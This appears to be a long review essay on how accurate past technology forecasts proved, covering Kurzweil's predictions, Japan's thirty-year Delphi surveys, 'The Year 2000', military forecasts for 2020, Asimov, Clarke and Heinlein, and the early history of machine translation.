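| Telephone answering machines ask callers what they want | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 | On some phones since 2018 |
| Translating telephones | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 | From 2014–15 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 | Not true |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 | Free phone apps since 2019 |

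Translating telephones arrived at least five years later than Kurzweil predicted and at least five years earlier than the researchers' median forecast in 2003. Microsoft launched Skype Translator, which translated speech during internet calls, in December 2014 and opened its preview to everyone in May 2015. Samsung built translation of ordinary phone calls into its phones in 2024, and Apple did so in 2025.

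Kurzweil did worst on the three statements that begin with "most". By 2016 a Stanford study had found that speech recognition was faster than typing, but in a survey that year only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Apple's voice assistant in public. In Moore and Marxer's earlier paper on the first four surveys, one respondent remarks that dictation also requires composing clear sentences aloud, which few people are used to doing. Several others thought that speech technology might work well but people might still choose another way of doing the job, and gave automatic airline reservations by telephone as an example. The median predicted date for these slipped from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, and "never" answers rose from 5% to 41%, because travellers had started booking on websites.

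The researchers were much less perceptive about their own tools. In 2003 most speech recognisers relied on hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of sound states linked by probabilities, and on n-grams, which predict each word from the few before it. Moore asked when most systems would have completely abandoned each method. The median answer was 2040 for hidden Markov models and 2100 for n-grams, and more than 40% of respondents said "never" to each. By 2015, after neural networks had begun to replace both, the medians were 2025 and 2030. Leading systems are now large neural networks that learn to turn sound directly into text. The same people put human-like conversation at 2050, perhaps because experts who can't imagine a different method have to estimate what the present one will achieve.

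Some statements could also be read in different ways. In 2015 someone dated pocket-sized listening machines to 1970, presumably thinking of hearing aids. Kurzweil's date of 2019 looks right if the phrase means a device that turns speech into text, since Google released a free app for this that year.

### What a moving date shows before the event happens

When a forecast date slips later, that can be evidence of bias even before the outcome is known. A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because someone who already expects to give a later date in six years should give that date now. Over many statements, then, revisions should move dates earlier about as often as later.

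In the speech surveys, every change in the median dates up to 2009 was to a later date. Between 1997 and 2003, the medians for seven of the twelve repeated statements moved later and the other five stayed the same. Between 2003 and 2009, nine moved later. Anyone who saw those sixteen revisions in 2009 could have concluded, without waiting for any of the events, that the field itself now considered the 1997 dates too early. The revisions then became more balanced, with seven later and two earlier between 2009 and 2015, and four later and five earlier between 2015 and 2021.

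For a single event, however, slippage can be entirely reasonable. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, no matter how long people have already waited. The median date is then n years away, where:

0.95ⁿ = 0.5, so n ≈ 13.5

If six years pass without the breakthrough, the median date is still 13.5 years away, so an expert can give a date six years later than before without making a mistake.

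This excuse doesn't work for a whole list of events, because about a quarter of the events with those odds should happen within six years. In 1997 the median dates for five statements fell between 2000 and 2007. If each date had fair even odds, at least two or three of the five statements should have come true by 2009. The 2009 respondents put all five between 2015 and 2022. With fair dates and independent events, the chance that none would have happened by 2009 is about 1 in 32. The events weren't independent, since better speech recognition would have helped them all. The dictation statement was also arguably true already. The result still suggests that the 1997 dates were too early.

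Slippage shows only that two panels disagree, and the later one can be wrong. Treating the slippage in the transcriber statement as a correction would have given a worse date. Respondents can also apply a stricter standard in later surveys, as people who are used to a working system start to notice what it still gets wrong. Different people attend each workshop too, though experience doesn't seem to explain the changes, because Moore's 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

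At George Washington University, Halal, Kull and Leffmann asked a panel about 85 technologies in four rounds over eight years to estimate how much its dates vary (*The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies*, 1999). The panel gave a probability as well as a year for each technology, so a reader can tell which ones it thought doubtful and which it thought distant. A date that varies little between rounds can still be inaccurate. The median date for the telephone chat stayed at 2050 for twelve years and was probably wrong by 25 years.

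### Japan's thirty-year surveys

Japan has the longest series of repeated forecasts. About every five years since 1971, government bodies have run a two-round Delphi survey on developments in science and technology over the next thirty years. The first covered 644 forecast events, which the surveys call "topics", and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Each of the first five surveys had between about 1,300 and 2,500 respondents. According to *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), most countries lost interest in such forecasts in the 1970s because nobody had foreseen the oil crisis. Japanese officials decided that they should update their information more often because the future was unpredictable.

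Expert panels later judged which topics had come true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a Japanese study of realisation rates, gives the results roughly twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of scoring | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
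| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

People usually quote the sum of the two middle columns, about 70%, most of which consists of topics that came only partly true. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, takes the 70% as a sign that the surveys are fairly reliable. The institute's later study, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), which mostly covers surveys from the 1990s to 2001, also arrives at about 70%. It counts unclearly worded topics as "partly realised" if they had come true to some degree.

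The verdicts also depend on the judges. The table implies that 84% of the 1977 topics had come at least partly true by 1994, but Cuhls gives 68% for the same survey. Events cannot un-happen, so either the judges or the set of topics must have changed. (For the other three early surveys, Cuhls gives 69%, 73% and 66%.)

The choice of topics can also raise the realisation rate. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, by NISTEP, the government institute that has run the series since 1992, reports a rate of 64% for the 1971 survey. But this covers only 530 of the 644 topics. NISTEP describes these as the topics expected before 1991, plus later-dated ones that had already come true. If none of the 114 omitted topics had come true, the rate for the full list was about 53%.

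The questions became harder over time, so the fall in fully realised topics, from 28% to 10%, is not clear evidence that forecasting skill declined. Short-term topics made up 24% of the 1971 survey and less than 2% of the 1992 one. Later surveys also included more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering. Judges tend to mark these topics as partly realised.

More topics become fully realised as time passes, but Yokoo found that the remaining 30% or so hardly shrinks. Many of these topics have either proved impossible for decades or no longer serve a purpose. Topics with early dates did better than topics with late ones. Yokoo didn't compare predicted years with actual years, because it was often hard to tell when something had come true, so the Japanese scores don't measure how many years off the forecasts were.

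### Information, space and medicine

A high share of the information and communications technology topics were fully realised. The early surveys described many services that people now get through the internet, though without using the word. In 1971, experts expected a worldwide network for travel and hotel reservations by 1980. The judges said that about 30% of the unrealised communications topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys had failed because something else met the same need. One was a global network of ISDN lines, a digital telephone service, which experts had forecast for 2004. The internet made it unnecessary.

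A judgement that there is little need for a technology can also become outdated quickly. The 1977 panel expected people to be able to program computers by voice in 1996. Scorers in 2009 marked this as unrealised because there was little need for it. Programmers can now describe what they want aloud to an AI agent, which writes the code.

Transport and energy had low realisation rates, and in space, cost was a major obstacle alongside technical difficulty. Of the space topics in the 1992 survey that were forecast for 2010 or later, only one or two had come even partly true by the end of 2009, compared with 29 out of 46 in the life sciences. Yokoo thinks the Delphi survey handles breakthroughs badly because a median hides the views of the few experts who foresee them.

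The topics Yokoo describes as realised early deserve some suspicion, however. She lists thirteen from 1992 that came more than five years ahead of forecast, but the judges had marked all thirteen as only partly realised. One was AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, which experts had expected in 2017 and the judges considered partly achieved in 2009.

Experts in the 1992 survey also expected meetings by video telephone in 2003, an automatic English–Japanese interpreting telephone in 2008 and a permanently crewed base on the Moon in 2015. Skype added Japanese to its spoken translation in April 2017, nine years after the date for the interpreting telephone. But the forecast was only for "development", which in NISTEP's definitions for the 1997 survey means reaching a technical goal such as a first prototype. Laboratories had prototypes for narrow subjects in the 1990s, so by that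 standard the forecast date was too late. NISTEP used separate terms for practical use and widespread use, which made its questions clearer than most of those in the speech surveys.

Cuhls objects to this kind of scoring altogether. It counts a topic as a failure even if a government dropped the technology because its priorities changed. Like the National Research Council's committee, she cares more about the decisions forecasts lead to than about their accuracy. In 1972, for example, ministries used the survey results to encourage companies to invest in the fax machine.

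### Dates that stayed fifteen years away

Because some topics recur, the Japanese surveys also show slippage over decades. The clearest case is a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. Experts expected it in 1993 when asked in 1977. In the next three surveys, two separate panels considered it:

| Survey | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 |
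| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 |

The date was always between 15 and 21 years away. NISTEP's 2009 survey put the development of a suitable drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032. The date for city-wide traffic control slipped more unevenly, jumping from 1983 to 1996 between the first two surveys and then moving by only a year in each of the next two.

Some apparent slippage comes from changes in the question. In 1971 experts expected a solar cell material that converted more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the judges marked this as achieved. The 1977 version added a very low price, and the forecast date was 1995. The 1987 version required large cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap but inefficient material, and the forecast date was 1998. A reader who followed "20% solar cells" through the surveys would see the date keep moving later, although the first goal had been met.

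The surveys repeat fewer questions exactly than the length of the series suggests. In the 1997 survey, 380 of the 1,072 topics were unchanged from the previous survey, 233 were revised and 459 were new, according to NISTEP's *「第6回技術予測調査」宇宙分野の結果について* (1997), a summary of the space results.

Forecast dates can also move between the rounds of a single Delphi survey. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the median date changed for about a fifth of topics, usually to two or three years later. The only new information the experts had was their colleagues' opinions. A change of two or three years between surveys is therefore weak evidence that anything has happened in the field.

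The most striking revision was about cloning. In 1971 the experts expected scientists to be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. In the 1997 survey they expected practical cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in July 1996, but her creators did not announce it until February 1997. NISTEP sent out the survey's two questionnaires between those dates, in August and December 1996. Practical use is a higher standard than producing a single sheep, but the experts put it almost two decades away when the central scientific problem had already been solved.

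In the Japanese original of her article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), Yokoo concludes that the 1971 survey's median date of 2000 for cloning should be taken to mean only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. If median dates thirty years away should be read this way, the year itself carries very little information.

The list of topics also changes with fashion. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the surveys for topics that mention AI and found 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010. In 2012, neural networks won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom in AI. The 2015 survey had six AI topics, and the 2025 survey had 44.

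## Old forecasts scored decades later

Japanese institutes scored their own country's surveys. Most other forecasters had no institute to do this, so outsiders have scored their work, usually by checking an old book after its dates had passed. The best-known case is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It drew on research from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded after working as a nuclear strategist at RAND.

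For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds rate the hundred "very likely" innovations in *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale. The ratings were 1 (a remarkable prediction that had materialised), 2 (a good one that had materialised), 3 ("not yet"), 4 (plain wrong) and 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. This standard is demanding, because a forecast with one "not yet" fails unless another judge calls it remarkable. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016).

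The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and lasers with many uses. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation (listed separately for days and for months), digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

How poor a 45% success rate is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser prefers to read this as a prediction that 90 to 95 of the hundred items would come true, though he also considers a milder reading, in which they gave most items perhaps a 65 to 90% chance. His evidence is a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn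 and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. At the upper end, that means odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%. Items on the "very likely" list should therefore have had a better chance than that, but fewer than half came true. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general knowledge question are typically right 70 to 80% of the time.

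### Computing against everything else

Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. The judges passed about 80% of those on computers and communication, and less than about half in every other field. He attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Cheaper components also let more people experiment, which kept those trends going, whereas hibernation had no comparable trend.

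Fye and colleagues found a similar advantage for forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic machines, though they could not explain it from their data. The most detailed evidence is about weapons. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a US Army project, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer.

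Kott and Perconti worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and their ten judges were senior Army scientists. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, someone anywhere in the world had a system that had passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. They chose this standard because armies often leave a finished weapon unused until there is a war. In the report's terms, they scored capability dates and ignored adoption dates. Judges could also give partial scores, such as 0.5 for "half true".

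The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. By category:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
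| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at targets in view | 0.50 |

If half-true forecasts count as successes, 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones succeeded. A gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Counting half-true forecasts as failures lowers the figures to 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, a gap that would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Both calculations treat the forecasts as independent, but they were not, because several describe closely related drones and guided munitions.

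The physical category, which scored lowest, contains two pairs of forecasts that nearly contradict each other. One source expected lasers on combat aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on any ground or air platform. The other pair, about electromagnetic guns, is similar. Those four forecasts were almost certain to average about one half, but they don't explain the gap. Dropping them, assuming one forecast in each pair was right, raises the category's average only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

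A more serious problem is that the forecasts were not equally difficult. One of the physical forecasts was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which Soviet tanks were already doing in the 1980s. Another was that a drone would carry a laser designator, and the US Army had tested such a drone, the Aquila, in the same decade. By Kott and Perconti's own standard, both forecasts were already true when they were made. The information forecasts may have included more like these, in which case the gap between the physical and information forecasts would partly reflect how much of the technology already existed.

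The same doubt applies to Albright's fields. "Pervasive business use of computers" was almost certain to happen by 2000, while months of human hibernation required a discovery that nobody had made. Still, computing's advantage appears in forecasts from both 1967 and the 1990s, with civilian and military judges using different rules, so it is unlikely to come from one panel's quirks.

Albright's explanation fits cheaper and faster hardware and the uses that follow directly from it, but it does not cover everything a computer might do. The machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests and the automatic translator that RAND forecast were also information technologies, yet they came more than thirty years late. In 1964, forecasters had no comparable trend in the quality of machine translation to extend.

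### A forecast for 2025, after 2025

In the mid-1990s Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines wrote *2025*, a book of scenarios that grew out of a three-year project for 18 large organisations. It rests on 107 statements about the world of 2025. The team called 83 of them highly probable and the other 24 slightly less so. About halfway to 2025, Hines scored his own team's forecasts in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009). He rated 71 (66%) "on track", 24 in need of "a boost", 8 "coming soon" and 4 "already happening". More than a dozen fellow futurists also scored the list, giving it an average of 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05.

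Hines concluded that futurists are more accurate than people think, and noted that his 66% was close to the 68% that the editor Edward Cornish found for 34 forecasts after thirty years. But Cornish counted only forecasts that had come true, and calling an item "on track" is itself a forecast. Now that 2025 is over, some of the items can be judged. Those below have fairly clear outcomes and are not a random sample.

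| Forecast for 2025 | Hines's mark in 2009 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide broadband for the middle classes | Already happening | True |
| Telephone calls within the US and within Europe effectively free | On track | True |
| Machine translation effective for many practical vocabularies | On track | True |
| AI as an aid to professionals and ordinary workers | On track | True |
| World population of about 8.4 billion | Needs a boost | About 8.2 billion |
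| Several trial runs at changing an asteroid's path | On track | NASA succeeded once, in 2022 |
| Cars capable of 120 miles per gallon in widespread use | On track | True only if electric cars count, by energy used |
| Fuel cells a predominant way of generating power | On track | False |
| Energy use per person in advanced nations a third below 1990 | On track | False |
| Moon mining and asteroid harvesting in their early stages | Needs a boost | False |
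| Hypersonic airliners common | Needs a boost | False |

At least eight of the 71 "on track" forecasts clearly failed. Besides fuel cells and energy use, they include a global currency, Antarctic icebergs towed to dry countries for water, factory-built housing as the norm in advanced nations, a new body of international law on migration and citizenship, the replacement of US Social Security after its collapse, and a nuclear disaster worse than Chernobyl. The world population forecast, which Hines had marked as off course, missed by only about 2%.

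Hines was generous to forecasts he wanted to come true. He wrote that the forecast for energy use would not come true if present trends continued, but marked it "on track" because he expected the public to start caring about limits. He acknowledges this bias and says he believed that concern about resources would eventually speed up solutions.

In his halfway review, Hines also thought that the team had expected too much too soon from genetics, where applying knowledge proved far more complicated than they had imagined. In information technology, events had often come faster than forecast. The "slightly less probable" list included both the forecast about AI as an aid to workers and one that mastodons would walk the earth again.

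### Kurzweil at ten years and at twenty

Comparing near and distant forecasts is cleanest when one person makes both at the same time. Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) comes close, because it describes 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who distrusted the ratings he found online, organised volunteers to score its predictions for each year.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine assessors rated as many as they liked as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had scored himself at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147 on a longer list.

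Armstrong had 34 assessors judge 105 of Ray Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and they gave 3,078 verdicts. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Counting true and weakly true together, Kurzweil's success rate was 24% at twenty years, compared with 42% or 30% at ten.

The two groups of volunteers who scored the 2009 predictions differed by 12 percentage points, so the size of the decline by 2019 depends on which group is used. It is 18 points from the lenient group's figure but only 6 from the harsh group's. Different people scored the 2019 predictions, so some of the decline could come from stricter judging. The share of predictions judged false is firmer evidence of a decline, because the 67% for 2019 is well above either group's figure for 2009.

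The predictions for 2019 were also bolder. All the assessors who rated them agreed that five were false, most of them about virtual reality, such as a "fully convincing" touch environment that surrounds the whole body. The prediction with the best average rating was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 may have been less accurate because they looked further ahead, or because he saved his wildest ideas for the later date.

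Some of the failures were a matter of timing. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019, which was false that year but true in many countries a year later because of the pandemic. Kurzweil's accuracy also varied by field, according to a reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020. The reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much biology and physical devices would change, for example by predicting computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, but had done much better on software such as live captions and translation apps.

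The way Armstrong divided up the text also affected the score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

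Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He chose these three because they had thought about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the writers' nonfiction.

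The results cover forecasts at least thirty years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the unclear | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first of the two percentages. The second counts every unclear case as a failure, which is right for near misses but too harsh on ambiguous forecasts.

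Arb also rated each forecast's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Among forecasts rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Many of the forecasts Heinlein got right overall were safe ones, such as that nobody would build a time machine.

Asimov made some impressive forecasts in 1964. He wrote that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote the same year that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

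People still dispute individual verdicts. Arb marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and a reader of Karnofsky's post cited that verdict as doubtful. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after Heinlein wrote, so the claim looks right unless "space travel" means trips for ordinary people. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer (2025) had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found ten of Arb's fourteen predictions and gave seven of them the same score as Arb did. It generally scored the other three more harshly.

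Most of these forecasts gave no date, which is their main weakness as evidence about timing. For these, Arb generally used the average forecast horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 forecasts were difficult, had a definite date and concerned what a technology could do. Arb judged 11 of them right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear.

### What a hit rate can prove

Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy concluded that we can learn very little about long-range forecasting from the studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti. His reasons included vague wording, missing probabilities and the lack of a baseline. Kott and Perconti had to discard O'Hanlon's long discussion of his uncertainties. They turned statements of the form "X is possible by 2020 if research goes well" into "X will be available by 2020", so their accuracy score of 0.76 covers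 claims that some of the forecasters never made.

Baselines are just as hard to find. Armstrong thought that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance, but nobody can say how often chance would succeed with predictions this varied. Open Philanthropy's review also rejects the random baselines that Fye and Mullins built for their own collections. A small study by Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente can be compared with coin tosses. According to Kott and Perconti, forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. So the forecasters probably knew something, though someone who predicted that none of the developments would occur might have done as well.

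Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, which makes it hard to compare forecasters or methods. The studies also didn't assign methods to forecasters at random. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate. The methods may be better, or people may use them mainly for subjects that are easier to predict. The old forecasts don't show whether a foundation that trains its staff in calibration will do better or worse than a 1960s think tank.

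Karnofsky accepts that there is no numerical benchmark, so he reads the predictions and judges how obvious they were at the time. He finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and the whole record about as good as one would expect from thoughtful people making a casual attempt. He also distinguishes overconfidence from inaccuracy, which critics tend to confuse. Kahn and Wiener were far too confident, but they still got about 45% of their bold predictions right, and he repeatedly sees rates of 40 to 50%. A person who is right about half the time on surprising claims is worth listening to, even if that person claims to be right 95% of the time.

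The harshest reply comes from Dan Luu, a programmer whose rival analysis Spicer cites. Luu scored the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list, reading each prediction strictly as written. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Kurzweil's own count was 127 out of 147, or 86%. His scores on overlapping sets of predictions are therefore 86%, 42%, 30% and 7%.

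Luu also objects to how Karnofsky used Armstrong's work. The 12% "true" for 2019 is a share of verdicts, not of predictions. Averaging the verdicts on each prediction gives only 3 of the 105 that round to "true" and 32 that are close to "false". Luu adds that some of the Asimov items Arb marked as right were questions about what might happen rather than predictions.

None of the futurists on Luu's list did well, so Luu added people remembered for good predictions, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half right. Luu admits that choosing people from memory biases the sample. According to Luu, the accurate predictors knew their subject in detail and went back over their mistakes, while the others applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

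Much of this disagreement is about what a forecast is for. Karnofsky is right that people can name important technologies decades ahead. By any reasonable scoring, the RAND panels, Kahn and Wiener, Asimov and *2025* all did so. But his evidence is little help in judging whether a forecast's stated year deserves trust, because so few of the Arb forecasts gave one. Luu's strict reading is better suited to judging dates, but it fails a prediction that came true two years late, which would be a small error for a forecast made thirty years ahead.

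### Whether the distant forecasts did worse

Putting the scores side by side gives no sign that accuracy falls with distance:

| Scored by | Forecast horizon | Judged right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | 38–39% | Happened close to the stated year |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% | Happened close to the stated year |
| Armstrong, for 2009 | 10 years | 42% or 30% | True or weakly true |
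| Armstrong, for 2019 | 20 years | 24% | True or weakly true |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–29 years | 76% | A working example existed by 2020 |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | 72% | Development occurred, or did not, as predicted |
| Albright | 33 years | About 45% | Judges' average rating of 2 or better |
| Arb Research | 30 years or more | 32–47% | Right, leaving out unclear cases |

The military forecasts appear twice as accurate as the forecasts of under ten years that Fye and colleagues scored, and about five times as accurate as the longer-range ones. Kott and Perconti find this encouraging, but the two studies measured different things. If a weapon predicted for 2020 arrived in 2000, Kott and Perconti's rule would count the forecast as a success, while Fye's would count it as a failure because the weapon arrived too early. Nearly every other pair of studies in the table also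 measured different things, so the effect of looking further ahead can be judged only within a single study.

The better of these is the one by Fye and colleagues. They looked at nine features of a forecast, including its source and subject, and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the stated year:

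permitted error = 0.3 × forecast horizon

A forecast counted as correct if it was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, which is a year and a half for a five-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year one. The success rate would be the same at every horizon if typical errors grew in proportion to the horizon and the same share of events eventually happened. It was 38 to 39% for forecasts of one to five years and six to ten years, but 14% for longer ones. Beyond ten years, either the errors grew faster than the horizon or more of the events never happened.

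This is evidence that forecasts more than a decade ahead were worse, even though the measure was lenient to them. We can infer little from it about forecasts thirty or fifty years ahead. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers because the collection had so few. "Eleven years or more" therefore means roughly eleven to twenty years.

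Fye and colleagues found an even split between early and late dates, whereas the RAND panels' misses were nearly all late. Both findings can be right if the even split leaves out open forecasts.

Mullins's 2018 follow-up could have filled the gap at long horizons, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned it, advised against drawing any major conclusion from it. According to Open Philanthropy's review, the problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which many forecasters hadn't meant. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so the forecast was too high. Scored as a claim about timing, it counts as correct, because the level reached 380 in about 2005 and a 30% tolerance on a 28-year horizon allows more than eight years. Conversely,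 a forecast that something will exist "by 2000" is correct if it appears in 1980, but can be scored as wrong because it appeared too early. Muehlhauser thinks the collection could still be useful to someone who scores it by another method.

The results for Kurzweil's two decades support the same conclusion as Fye's figures, but more weakly. None of these studies uses the same rule to score both near-term forecasts and forecasts made more than twenty years ahead.

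## Machine translation: promised in five years, delivered in fifty

Scores for long lists of forecasts show how often the dates were wrong but rarely why. The history of a single technology can show why, and machine translation has an unusually full record. People have been predicting when it would arrive since 1954, and both its promoters and its critics wrote down their reasons.

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the Russian sentences onto cards, and the machine took six or seven seconds to translate each one. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who founded the project, had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation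 might well be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages.

### 250 words and six rules

The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and word parts, and six rules for choosing meanings and word order. Numbered tags on the dictionary entries triggered the rules. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its tag, 141, made the program check the previous word for tag 241, which selected "about", or 242, which selected "of". The word *nauka* ("science") carried tag 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of".

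The Georgetown linguists had written the sentences, tags and rules to fit one another. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 of the sentences, and most are variations on a few patterns, such as TNT being prepared from coal and starch being produced from potatoes. The demonstration proved that a computer could apply such rules, but it could not show how many rules ordinary Russian would need, which the forecast depended on. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He therefore expected the rules to multiply by about 17 while the vocabulary multiplied by 80, but a program tested only on sentences written to fit its rules gave no evidence for this.

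Dostert was more careful than the newspapers. He said it was not yet possible to put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. The *Christian Science Monitor* still reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages within a few years.

The same event produced two forecasts about equipment. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special translating machine in three to five years. Ubell (1954) reported that Dostert gave the same three to five years for machines that could read printed pages and replace the card punching. When people give the same figure for problems in linguistics, computer design and optics, it probably means little more than "soon".

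The expected date for a page reader then slipped. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler, who led the translation group at the University of Washington, expected one in about two years. In 1959 the best estimates were that it was still about five years away. Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that could read print in most ordinary typefaces in 1976, about 17 years after the later of Dostert's dates.

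### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, became the first paid researcher in machine translation when MIT hired him in 1951. In late 1958 he visited most of the American research groups. By then the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers worldwide. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he concluded that fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

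His argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In its example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that "pen" here means a playpen, not a writing pen. A translator into French has to know this too, because French uses different words for the two.

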